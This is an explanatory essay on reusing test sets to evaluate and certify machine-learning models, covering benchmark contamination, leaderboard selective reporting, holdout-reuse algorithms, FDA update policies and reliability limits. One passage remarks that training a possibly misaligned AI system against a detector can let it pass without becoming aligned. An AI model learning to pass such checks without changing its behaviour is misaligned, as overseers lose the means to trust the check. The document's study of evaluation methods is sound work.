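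For two equally good models tested on 1,000 images, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is √(d/1,000), where d is the share of images that only one of them classifies correctly. If both models are 75.6% accurate and their errors are unrelated, d is 37% and the standard deviation is 1.9 percentage points. With the observed d of 15%, the standard deviation is 1.2 points.

A test set can also reliably evaluate more models when the models are similar. By the standard calculation, ImageNet's 50,000 test images are enough to score about 257,000 models, all within one percentage point of their true accuracy, with 95% confidence. Allowing for similarity raises that number about fourfold. Under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and errors on the rest are unrelated, it rises to about 100 million. These figures apply to models fixed in advance.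 When developers use test scores to choose their next models, the calculation must cover far more possible models, so 100 million is less excessive than it seems.

This explanation is less reassuring for a developer who repairs specific failures. Two detectors that each miss 2% of aircraft agree on at least 96% of images even if they have no failure in common. Two models can therefore agree on nearly all images and still disagree on every image that either one gets wrong, and a targeted repair is meant to change the model's answers on such images.

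Reusing a test set also does less harm when the task has more classes. A developer who learns that an answer is wrong knows the right one if there are two classes, but still has 999 possibilities if there are 1,000. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* proves that, when the developer starts with no knowledge of the labels and makes few queries relative to the size of the test set, the possible bias is at most about √(k/(nm)), ignoring a logarithmic factor. Here k is the number of queries, each of which returns a score, n is the number of test examples and m is the number of classes. Reaching a given bias therefore takes at least about m/2 times as many queries as with two classes.

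The paper also reports a deliberate attempt to overfit ImageNet. The attacker starts with a good model, keeps only its two most likely answers for each image, and uses test scores to choose between them. The best version gained about 3 points after 5,000 queries. A developer is unlikely to do this by accident. But an aircraft detector that decides whether a patch of sky contains an aircraft has only two classes, so it gets little of the protection that many classes provide.

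Recht and colleagues suggest two further reasons why reusing a test set does little harm. Researchers tend to build only on results that clearly beat the previous best, which limits how much they learn from the test set. Standard training methods may also produce models too similar for anyone to find one that fits the test set by luck. Their experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

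### Selecting with a test and training against it

A developer can use a test to reject finished models or to shape a model during training, and the second use makes the test unreliable much faster. Suppose one training plan in ten produces a good detector, meaning one that reliably detects banked aircraft. A test passes 90% of good detectors and 10% of bad ones. Of 100 detectors, 9 of the 10 good ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 bad ones. A detector that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being good, compared with 10% before the test.

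That chance stays at 50% no matter how many detectors the developer discards, as long as each new plan is made without using the earlier results. Suppose the developer instead trains each detector on the test cases until it passes. If a bad detector can learn those cases without learning to handle banked aircraft, nearly every detector will pass, and the chance that a passing detector is good will drop back towards 10%. People who try to detect misaligned AI systems, ones with goals their developers did not intend, face the same choice between saving a detector for the end of training and training the system against it.

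The argument depends on some of the plans being good and the test being informative. If only 1% of plans work and good detectors are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a pass raises the chance that a plan works from 1% to about 2%. The plans may also share a flaw, and then drawing another does not help. Real developers also use the last score to choose the next plan instead of drawing at random. Their practice lies between rejecting models and training against the test, and the benchmark results suggest that developers who see only scores usually stay close to rejecting models, which is harmless. Retraining on images that resemble the known failures is closer to training against the test.

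### Where benchmark scores did mislead

Some benchmarks have misled their users badly. Adaptive overfitting was seldom the main reason.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems designed to match GSM8k, a public collection of school arithmetic problems from 2021. People wrote all the new problems without help from language models. Annotators trying to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Other annotators solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes.

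Some language models still did up to 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models did at least somewhat worse. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8k problems tended to drop more (rank correlation 0.6), which suggests that part of the test had leaked into their training data. Two models trained on text from before GSM8k did about equally well on both sets. Leakage does not explain every drop, since some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on GSM1k, and their developers may have tuned them for the ranking.

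Selective reporting can mislead even when the test questions are always new. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, visitors ask whatever they like and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high, even if nobody used one result to build the next version. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

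Singh and colleagues also trained models on data from the Arena. Raising the share of Arena data in the training set from zero to 70% lifted the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test of similar questions. A model can improve this way without seeing leaked answers, by learning what Arena visitors ask and which answers they like. The gain may not carry over to other users.

The 2026 evidence from coding benchmarks concerns leaked data and faulty scoring. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that ask a model to fix a real bug in public software, and automatic tests check each fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct fixes or check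 for things the problem never mentions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% does not apply to the rest of the benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that the model often failed.

OpenAI also used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes from memory. An OpenAI model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In at least one case, recalling the software's later release notes apparently helped. The audit gives no estimate of how many points leakage added overall. OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but in July 2026 it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now rates the older benchmark "Flawed"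 on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

| Evidence | Main problem | Size | Would hiding the test set have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10 | New images that models find harder | 3 to 15 points | No |
| Kaggle competitions | Adaptive overfitting | About 1 point among the leaders | Yes, if it covered the scores |
| GSM1k | Leaked training data, at least in part | Up to 8% | Yes |
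| Chatbot Arena | Selective reporting | Depends on the number of versions | Only if every result counted |
| SWE-bench Verified | Leaked training data and faulty tests | 16% of problems faulty, effect of leakage unknown | For the leakage only |

### How far this reaches certification

Kaggle entrants saw scores but not the test labels. ImageNet researchers could look at the images they tested on, but by custom they did not train on them. A developer who retrains on individual failures has gone further than either group, and the damage may not show in an average. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, the detector missed 18 of the 60 banked aircraft. If it were retrained on those 18 images and memorised them, its measured miss rate on banked aircraft would fall from 30% to zero, while its true rate might hardly change. The overall miss rate would be wrong by only 0.18 percentage points.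 A study that compares overall scores could therefore find almost no overfitting, even if the test set could no longer measure performance on banked aircraft.

The slices are also far smaller than the 10,000 examples that Roelofs and colleagues recommend. A slice of 60 images is smaller than any of the test sets they set aside as outliers.

Benchmarks are mostly used to rank models, and the rankings held even where the scores changed. A certificate, however, requires an absolute level of performance. If a rule had required 80% accuracy on ImageNet, PNASNet would have passed on the original images with 82.9% and failed on the new ones with 72.2%, even though it stayed near the top of the ranking. One percentage point of overfitting is minor for a classifier that is right 55% of the time, but a detector that appears to meet a limit of 2% missed aircraft could really miss 3%.

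If Recht and colleagues are right about the cause of the ImageNet drop, keeping the test set secret would not have prevented it, because a hidden set drawn from the original images would have given roughly the original scores. Their experiment gives a certifier a reason to have other people collect the test data, and to check how they choose their images.

Kaggle's good record also comes from contests that ended with a hidden test. Entrants knew that the private score would decide the prizes, so they had a reason not to chase the public score. The record is good evidence that developers can safely reuse a validation set when a hidden test follows, but much weaker evidence that they could do without the hidden test. ImageNet researchers worked for years without such a test, so their record is better evidence about reuse without one. However, it comes from the experiment that could not rule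 out an equal loss for every model.

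## The case for controlled reuse, and what to do after a failed test

Kaggle runs its final test once, after the contest closes, but a certifier has to plan for developers who fail, repair their detector and come back. Using a new test set for every attempt would be simplest, but filming enough steeply banked aircraft could take months of flying. Statisticians who study data reuse think the certifier can often keep the old set. In their view, a test set becomes less reliable as developers learn from it, so a certifier who tells them less can use it for longer.

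Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for controlled reuse of a test set. In each one, the developer submits every model to a program that scores it on the hidden data and determines how much of the result to report.

### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe a program called Thresholdout. The developer may use the training data freely, while the program guards a second set, the holdout. For each model it does the following:

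1. It calculates the model's score on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, it reports the training score. The developer learns only that the scores roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout score with a small random error added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 percentage points, the program returns 1% for a detector that misses 1% of aircraft on the training images and 3% on the holdout. If the detector misses 6% on the holdout instead, the program returns 6% plus or minus the random error, and the developer uses up one unit. The program also adds random noise to the threshold, so that a developer can't work out the holdout score by submitting models whose two error rates differ by about 4 points.

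The noise makes the answers differentially private, meaning that replacing any one holdout image changes the probability of any answer by at most a small factor. A developer overfits by tuning the model to quirks of particular holdout images, which is harder when the answers barely depend on any one image.

The guarantee covers m models, however the developer chooses them. With probability 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true score until B models have had training scores wrong by more than τ/2, where B is the budget. The required number of holdout examples grows with ln(m/β)/τ², multiplied by B or, for large budgets, by roughly √B. The developer can therefore test a huge number of models as long as few of them overfit. The proof assumes that the holdout is an independent sample from the population of interest and that the developer has no other access to it.

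Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data with 10,000 attributes and random yes-or-no labels, so no classifier could be expected to beat 50% accuracy on new data. The training set and the holdout had 10,000 examples each. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, kept the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and combined them by vote into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, even though checking each attribute against the holdout looks like good practice. When the analyst made the same checks through Thresholdout, this overfitting disappeared.

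In a second version, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal that would give about 61% accuracy if combined perfectly. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the method had not hidden the real pattern along with the noise. The team used smaller settings than its proof requires, so the experiment shows the method working outside its guarantee.

Two features make Thresholdout awkward for an aircraft detector. First, a large network makes very few errors on its training images, so its training and holdout scores will nearly always differ and every query will use up budget. The developer can avoid this by using a validation score in place of the training score, since the proof allows the initial estimate to come from any source. Second, the threshold can make the reported score too imprecise for a certifier. With a threshold of 4 points, a detector with a reported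 miss rate of 1% could miss as many as 5% of aircraft in the holdout, so the reported score can't show whether it meets a limit of 4%.

### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) deals with competition leaderboards, where participants mostly need to know whether they have beaten their own best result. The Ladder algorithm keeps each participant's best published score and compares each new submission's score with it. If the new score is better by more than a fixed step, the algorithm publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

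If the step is 1 percentage point and the published miss rate is 6%, a detector that misses 5.4% leaves the published rate at 6%, while one that misses 4.7% lowers it to 5%. The published rate can improve at most 100 times, however many models the participant submits, and from most submissions the participant learns only that the model was not a clear improvement.

For k submissions and n test examples, the published score stays within roughly (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true score of the best model so far. When a leaderboard gives exact scores, the worst-case error grows with √(k/n) instead. The guarantee holds however the participant behaves, but it doesn't cover models that failed to improve, and it assumes one account per participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant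 holds. A certifier would face the same problem if a company submitted detectors through several subsidiaries.

A suitable step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the new model and the best one. They call this test a heuristic because it doesn't account for the number of submissions or the participant's use of earlier answers.

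They attacked this version with random guesses at 4,000 hidden labels, combining the successful guesses by vote as in the earlier coin-flip example. Kaggle's method, which gives scores to five decimal places, reported a large improvement that did not exist. The Ladder's error was no larger than expected from picking the luckiest random guess. They also reran 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder swapped a few neighbouring places in the top ten, but the differences were not statistically significant, so participants would have lost little.

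### The Generic Holdout

A certifier decides only whether a model meets the requirement, so it does not need a leaderboard. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes a method of the same name for scientific research that returns only yes or no. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that journals could hold the hidden data and answer researchers this way. An outside laboratory would do nearly the same for a certifier.

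Its guarantee depends on when testing stops. Let s be the largest number of hypotheses the researcher may test, k the number of yes answers after which testing ends, and p the chance that a given false hypothesis passes. The chance of accepting at least one false hypothesis is at most s^k · p.

For a developer who stops at the first yes, k is 1 and the bound is s · p, the same Bonferroni bound that applies to s models fixed in advance. Each time such a developer chooses another model to test, every earlier answer has been no. The tenth model is whatever the developer would submit after nine such answers, so in principle the developer could have written it down before the first test.

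The error rate allowed for each test shrinks quickly if testing continues after a model passes. With ten models and an overall risk of 5%, each test can be allowed to pass a bad model 0.5% of the time if testing ends at the first pass, but only 0.005% of the time if it ends at the third. The guarantee also requires that the developer learn only whether each model passed. Nakkiran and Błasiok warn against revealing how clearly a hypothesis passed or failed.

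### How many images the guarantees need

The table applies the published formulas to the standard used earlier: 95% confidence that every estimated miss rate is within 2 percentage points of the true one. For the Ladder, the guarantee covers only the best model so far.

| What the developer learns | Images for 50 models | Images for 5,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 840,000 | 116 million |
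| Thresholdout's answers, with a budget of ten | 320 million | 500 million |
| The Ladder's answers, with the best choice of step | 4.4 million | 6.4 million |
| Yes or no, stopping at the first yes | 9,500 | 15,300 |

For fifty models, the guarantees of Thresholdout and the Ladder need more images than publishing exact scores would. The number of images they need grows more slowly as models are added, but Thresholdout would need fewer images only with tens of thousands of models. The proofs are also conservative. Both teams got good results with 10,000 examples or fewer, and Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use. But a certifier who uses a smaller set than the proofs require has only experimental evidence that the method works, not a guarantee.

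Researchers who work on medical devices have reached a similar view. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), a team of six, four of whom worked at the FDA, write that methods based on differential privacy need either test sets too large for many applications or a great deal of noise. They include a method for medical classifiers that some of them had helped develop (Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues, 2021). They therefore use only yes-or-no answers. Returning only yes-or-no answers is also the only mechanism in the table that a certifier with a few thousand images could use without losing the guarantee.

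### Ten attempts on fresh images

Fresh images do not protect a certifier against repeated attempts. In the earlier example, a detector with a true miss rate of 5% faced a limit of 4% on 1,000 images, and it passed by luck about 8% of the time. If its developer can try again on a new set after every failure, the chance of at least one pass in ten independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.08)¹⁰ ≈ 57%.

Nobody has overfitted anything here. Each test is a fair sample, but the certifier keeps only the result of the last one.

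Retesting an unchanged detector on fresh images is worse than reusing the same ones, because each new set gives it another chance to pass by luck. If the certifier runs it ten times on the same images, it gets the same result each time, and its chance of certification stays at 8%. The developer could instead submit ten different detectors to the same set. As long as the certifier reports only a verdict and stops at the first pass, the chance that any of them passes wrongly is at most ten times the chance for one.

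Making each test larger is therefore more useful. On 4,000 images, the detector with a true miss rate of 5% has about a 0.16% chance of appearing to meet the 4% limit. Over ten attempts, the risk is at most 1.6%, even if the certifier uses the same 4,000 images every time. Ten fresh sets of 1,000 images would use 10,000 images and leave the risk at 57%. This is the best argument for controlled reuse in certification, and it requires no noise or budget.

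The calculation protects only against detectors that are clearly too weak. One with a true miss rate of 4.2% would still pass a 4,000-image test about 28% of the time, and repeated attempts would quickly raise its chance of passing at least once. A certifier who wants to keep such detectors out has to set the pass mark below the limit or collect many more images.

### Limits on attempts and stricter pass marks

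A certifier can limit the number of attempts. A limit of three fresh tests of 1,000 images lowers the 5% detector's chance of passing from 57% to 22%. The limit works only if the certifier can count the attempts. A developer might rename the product after a failure or take it to a different certification body, so these bodies would need to share a record of failed tests.

The certifier can also make later attempts harder. One method allows a total risk of 5% and assigns half of what remains to each attempt: 2.5% to the first, 1.25% to the second, and so on. The sum never exceeds 5%, so the developer may try as often as it likes. For 1,000 images and a detector with a true miss rate of 5%, this gives the following pass marks.

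| Attempt | Most misses allowed in 1,000 images |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36 |
| 2 | 34 |
| 3 | 33 |
| 4 | 31 |
| 5 | 30 |

The stricter marks also make good detectors more likely to fail. A detector with a true miss rate of 3% would pass a plain 4% test about 97% of the time. Under the stricter marks, it passes the first attempt about 88% of the time and, if it fails the first four, passes the fifth about 55% of the time. The developer may feel that the rules have changed partway through, so the certifier should publish the whole schedule before the first test. A larger test set again makes good detectors less likely to fail, because it separates a 3% detector from a 5% one more clearly.

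### What to tell a developer who fails

Reporting only pass or fail protects the test set, but the developer doesn't learn what to fix. They may then collect more data of every kind, or submit small variations of the model in the hope that one passes. More detailed feedback makes them more likely to fix the model's actual weaknesses, but it also makes it easier to fit the next model to the test set.

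The margin for a second attempt depends on how many different messages a developer could receive after failing the first, by the counting argument described earlier. The table shows the 95% margin when both attempts use the same 1,000 images.

| What the certifier reveals | Possible messages | Margin of error at the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the model failed | 1 | 4.3 points |
| The worst of 20 slices | 20 | 5.8 points |
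| The overall miss rate | 960 | 7.3 points |
| Pass or fail on each of 20 slices | About 1 million | 9.4 points |
| The miss rate on each of 20 slices, 50 images apiece | About 10³⁴ | 20 points |
| The failing images | No useful limit | No guarantee |

These are worst cases, and the record of public benchmarks suggests that developers who see only scores usually do much less damage, but the order is still informative. Naming the worst slice reveals less about the test set than publishing the overall miss rate, and it is far more useful, because a developer can plan flights after hearing "steep banks" but not after hearing "4.7%". If the certifier wants to comment on every slice, a pass or fail for each reveals much less than exact figures.

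No counting argument covers releasing the failing images, because the developer can train on them until the model has memorised them. Hawkins and colleagues want to keep even descriptions of failures from developers, which would rule out naming a slice. That seems too strict for a detector that has already failed. If the developer gets only a general description, such as "steep banks over water", they still have to find new examples of that condition, and a model that handles those has probably improved.

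Certifiers could avoid much of this conflict by holding two sets. They would use the first for diagnosis, disclosing everything about it, including the images, and give only verdicts on the second. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest a similar arrangement for researchers who want exact statistics on a confirmed hypothesis, and Dwork and colleagues mention a separate data set for correcting estimates. The first set would soon lose its value as evidence, but nobody would rely on it for that. Certifiers would need a second collection of labelled images, which could be the smaller of the two.

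### Replacing part of the set

Some certifiers will want to reuse images after disclosing them, replacing only part of the test set as a compromise. The FDA's advice for computer-assisted detection, described earlier, is to draw test cases at random from a larger collection that grows over time. This works well if the company's developers see only summary results, but much less well if they see the failures.

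Suppose a certifier draws 1,000 images at random from a pool of 10,000 for each test and shows the developer every failure. In the worst case, the developer trains the detector to recognise those images and it learns nothing general. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% then appears to miss 4.5% on the second test, because about a tenth of the images were also in the first test and the detector now gets all of those right. After three failed attempts the figure is about 3.6%, and the detector will probably pass the 4% limit without having improved on new images.

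Removing only the disclosed failures from the pool does not help. The detector misses 500 images in the original pool. If the certifier takes out the 50 that appeared in the first test, the detector misses 450 of the remaining 9,950, which is again 4.5%. The pool has become easier because the certifier removed only hard images. To avoid this bias, the certifier has to retire the whole draw, including the images the detector handled correctly.

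New images can also show whether old ones have leaked. If half of a 1,000-image test is new, the certifier can compare the miss rates on the two halves. A detector that misses 1% of the aircraft in old images and 5% in equally difficult new ones has almost certainly adapted to the old set, and the certifier should rely on the new half alone. But the comparison is not very sensitive. With 500 images in each half and miss rates around 4%, chance alone can produce a gap of about 2.4 points, so a leak with a smaller effect would go unnoticed.

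### How approved models can decline

Developers also come back with new versions of models that the certifier has already approved. If each update only has to be about as good as the version it replaces, the model can become much worse over a series of approvals. In drug trials, statisticians call this bio-creep.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for software that diagnoses a disease. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one and lowered the other by no more than 5 percentage points.

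In one simulation, every update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the developer alternated which measure lost points. The rule allowed each update, but after ten of them both measures would be 6.25 points below where they started. When the approval policy compared each update only with the last approved version, the software declined consistently, even though the policy tested updates on newly collected patient data.

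Comparing every update with the original version guards against the software becoming worse than the original, but it allows the software to lose all its later gains. In a second simulation, where updates first improved and then alternated between declining and improving, this policy approved versions of widely varying quality. Feng and colleagues prefer policies that require an update to be acceptable compared with every earlier approved version, and that limit the expected number or proportion of bad approvals. These policies prevented the steady decline. In the second simulation, though, simply comparing each update with the last version gave the best average performance because it approved good updates faster.

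An absolute limit gives an aircraft detector some protection from bio-creep. If the certificate requires a miss rate of at most 4%, a series of updates could raise a detector's miss rate from 2% to near 4%, but a detector far above the limit would pass the test only by luck. The certifier would have to apply the limit to the important slices too.

The policies assume that the patients and the data source stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that this kind of sequential testing controls errors only if the data come from one distribution throughout.

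### Testing updates on one reused set

The 2022 study with FDA researchers examines how a regulator could test a series of updates on a single data set. The developer learns only whether each update was approved. Unlike a developer seeking a first certificate, it continues submitting updates after an approval, so the tree of histories for fifteen updates has 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 places where an update could be tested. If the regulator accepts a 10% risk of ever approving a bad update and divides that risk equally among these places, each test can have at most a 0.0003% chance of approving a bad update, and very few good updates would pass.

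Feng and colleagues recover some of the lost power in three ways. In the first, the error allowance for a test passes to later tests when the regulator approves the update. The second accounts for the similarity between successive models, which tend to make the same mistakes. In the third, the developer declares in advance exactly how it would update the model if it ignored the test results. The correction is smaller when the real updates stay closer to this plan.

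They first simulated a developer trying to exploit a test set of only 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so none of the 50 updates improved it. Testing each update at the 10% level without correction approved at least one inferior update in 75% of the runs. By the end, the model's area under the curve (the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) appeared on the test set to have risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025. All the corrected procedures kept the risk of a bad approval to the intended 10%.

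In the second simulation, the test set had 800 cases and the developer retrained on a growing supply of data, so most updates were real improvements. The procedures allowed 15 tests.

| Procedure | Average number of updates approved |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for every possible history | 2 |
| Passing on the allowance after an approval | 4.5 |
| The same, with a correction for similar models | 5 |
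| The same, with a plan declared in advance | 5.5 |

The final approved model scored 0.80 on average with the declared plan and 0.75 with equal shares. Feng and colleagues found the same ranking, with smaller differences, on real intensive care data, where a model predicted dangerously low blood pressure and the test set held 500 admissions. A test set of a few hundred cases can evidently support more than one decision. However, these results come from simple models, and most of the gain came from passing on the allowance, which any regulator could do without asking for a plan.

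### Predetermined change control plans

The FDA traditionally approved software in a fixed form and reviewed later changes separately. In a 2019 discussion paper, it proposed letting a company describe its intended changes in advance, along with a protocol for checking them, and then release updates without further review. Feng and colleagues noted that the proposal did not give a specific design for the protocol, and wrote their study to provide one.

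The proposal has since become an established route to market. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The company can then release an update that follows the plan without a new submission, while a change outside the plan may need one.

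The protocol must cover the company's data, retraining and performance tests, including the criteria that an update has to meet. The company largely chooses the statistical method, subject to the FDA's review, so it could commit to a fresh test set for each update, or to one hidden set for all updates, with only the verdicts revealed and a declining error allowance. It could also promise to compare each update with every approved version. A plan that required only that updates perform as well as the current version would allow bio-creep.

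The EU AI Act has a related rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. If the provider set out a change in advance and the initial assessment covered it, the change does not count as a substantial modification and so does not require a new assessment. As with the FDA's plans, the assessor has to judge the testing procedure before seeing the models it will be used on.

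## The case that no fixed test set is enough

Controlled reuse can at best make an old test set as trustworthy as a new one. Reliability engineers, who study how often systems fail, argue that even a new set, kept secret and used once, supports only modest claims about rare failures. A few thousand images contain very little information about events that happen once in a million, and images collected this year cannot include conditions that first arise next year.

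### What a flawless test proves

If a detector's true miss rate is p, the chance that it finds the aircraft in all of n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below some limit, the certifier needs enough images that a detector exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of a flawless result:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a limit of p = 0.1%, n is 2,995 images. When p is small, n is roughly 3/p, so a limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many images. A single miss raises the required number by more than half.

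| Claim, with 95% confidence | Images needed with no misses | Images needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| Miss rate below 0.01% | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

In the earlier example, the validation set held 60 steeply banked aircraft. If a retrained detector found the aircraft in 60 new images of steeply banked aircraft, the result would show only that its miss rate on such images is below about 4.9%. To show a miss rate below 1%, the detector would have to find the aircraft in all of 299 such images. Only 0.6% of images show steeply banked aircraft, so a random sample would need about 50,000 images to contain 299 of them on average, and about 55,000 to be 95% sure of containing at least 299.

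A test that allows no misses also often rejects good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit of 0.1%, has only a 22% chance of passing a test of 2,995 images. A certifier who wants such detectors to pass has to use a larger test set and allow some misses.

### Failure rates beyond the reach of testing

Safety requirements for whole systems are far stricter than any figure in the table. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. They think this is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But demonstrating compliance with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion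 hours of failure-free testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer should believe after a flawless test. If the observer started with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 flawless hours, the system has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and only a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. To be more confident than this, the observer must have had good reasons for confidence before the test.

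In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. Butler and Finelli also considered shortening the test by repairing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Even if the trend they fitted to six experimental programs continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

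Repair becomes less productive over time because the most frequent faults cause failures first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Retraining a detector on its failures should follow a similar pattern. The common weaknesses appear in the first few rounds, and the rest may be too rare to find in any validation set of practical size.

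*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more frequent than deaths, so a few million failure-free miles would be enough to show an acceptable rate for those.

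These numbers are in hours and miles, but they apply to images in the same way. Running the test is quick, because a computer can process recorded images much faster than a camera takes them. It is harder to find enough independent encounters and label them correctly. Simulation could supply millions of images, but the result would then depend on how closely they resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which revisited their argument after two decades. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so the larger source of doubt was now whether the test equipment could be trusted.

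### When a modest claim is enough

Some systems need much less from the detector. Suppose another aircraft comes onto a collision course once in 100,000 flight hours, and the pilot fails to see one such aircraft in 1,000. If the pilot's failures are unrelated to the detector's, a detector that misses 10% of these aircraft gives a collision rate of

1/100,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = one in a billion hours.

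A certifier could confirm a miss rate below 10% with 29 flawless encounters.

But the pilot and the detector may find the same aircraft hard to see. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but much less than it would have if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for every program. If the pilot overlooks one in ten of the aircraft that the detector misses, instead of one in 1,000, the detector's miss rate has to be below 0.1%, and the test needs 2,995 flawless encounters instead of 29. The certifier would also need evidence of how often the pilot and the detector miss the same aircraft, and a test of the detector alone does not provide it.

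Engineers disagree about how far the pessimistic calculations apply. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that people who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, says that testing cannot in practice show a low enough failure rate for systems like avionics. Littlewood and Strigini say that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit, because how strong a claim engineers can justify depends on the system and the evidence they can collect about it. Testing may be able to show that an aircraft detector is reliable enough to back up an attentive pilot, but probably not that it is reliable enough to replace the pilot's eyes.

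### Representative images or difficult ones

A random sample contains so few banked aircraft that a certifier might add more. Willers and colleagues at Bosch warn against this, because adding rare scenarios breaks the assumption that the test images come from the same distribution as those in service. But AMLAS calls for verification data chosen to try to make the model fail.

An average over a representative test set can hide failures on rare inputs. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that such an average also counts every error equally, although misclassifying a can in the road is much less serious than misclassifying a pedestrian. They want developers to write test cases for the corner cases that matter and to rank failures by severity.

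A certifier can have both kinds of evidence by weighting separate results, as mentioned earlier. The method requires strata, groups of conditions that do not overlap and together cover the whole operational domain, and a separate random sample from each. With mᵢ for the miss rate in stratum i and wᵢ for its share of real encounters, the overall miss rate is

M = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

Suppose the certifier tests 1,000 steeply banked aircraft and 1,000 others. The detector misses 100 of the banked aircraft and 20 of the others. Simply pooling the images gives a miss rate of 6%, which describes a world where half of all aircraft bank steeply. With the real share of 0.6%, the estimate is

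0.006 × 10% + 0.994 × 2% = 2.05%.

The certifier's overall estimate is slightly less precise, with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a random sample of 2,000 images. But its estimate for banked aircraft rests on 1,000 images. The random sample would contain about 12, and even if the model missed none of them, the certifier could only conclude that the miss rate is below 22%.

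### When nobody knows the weights

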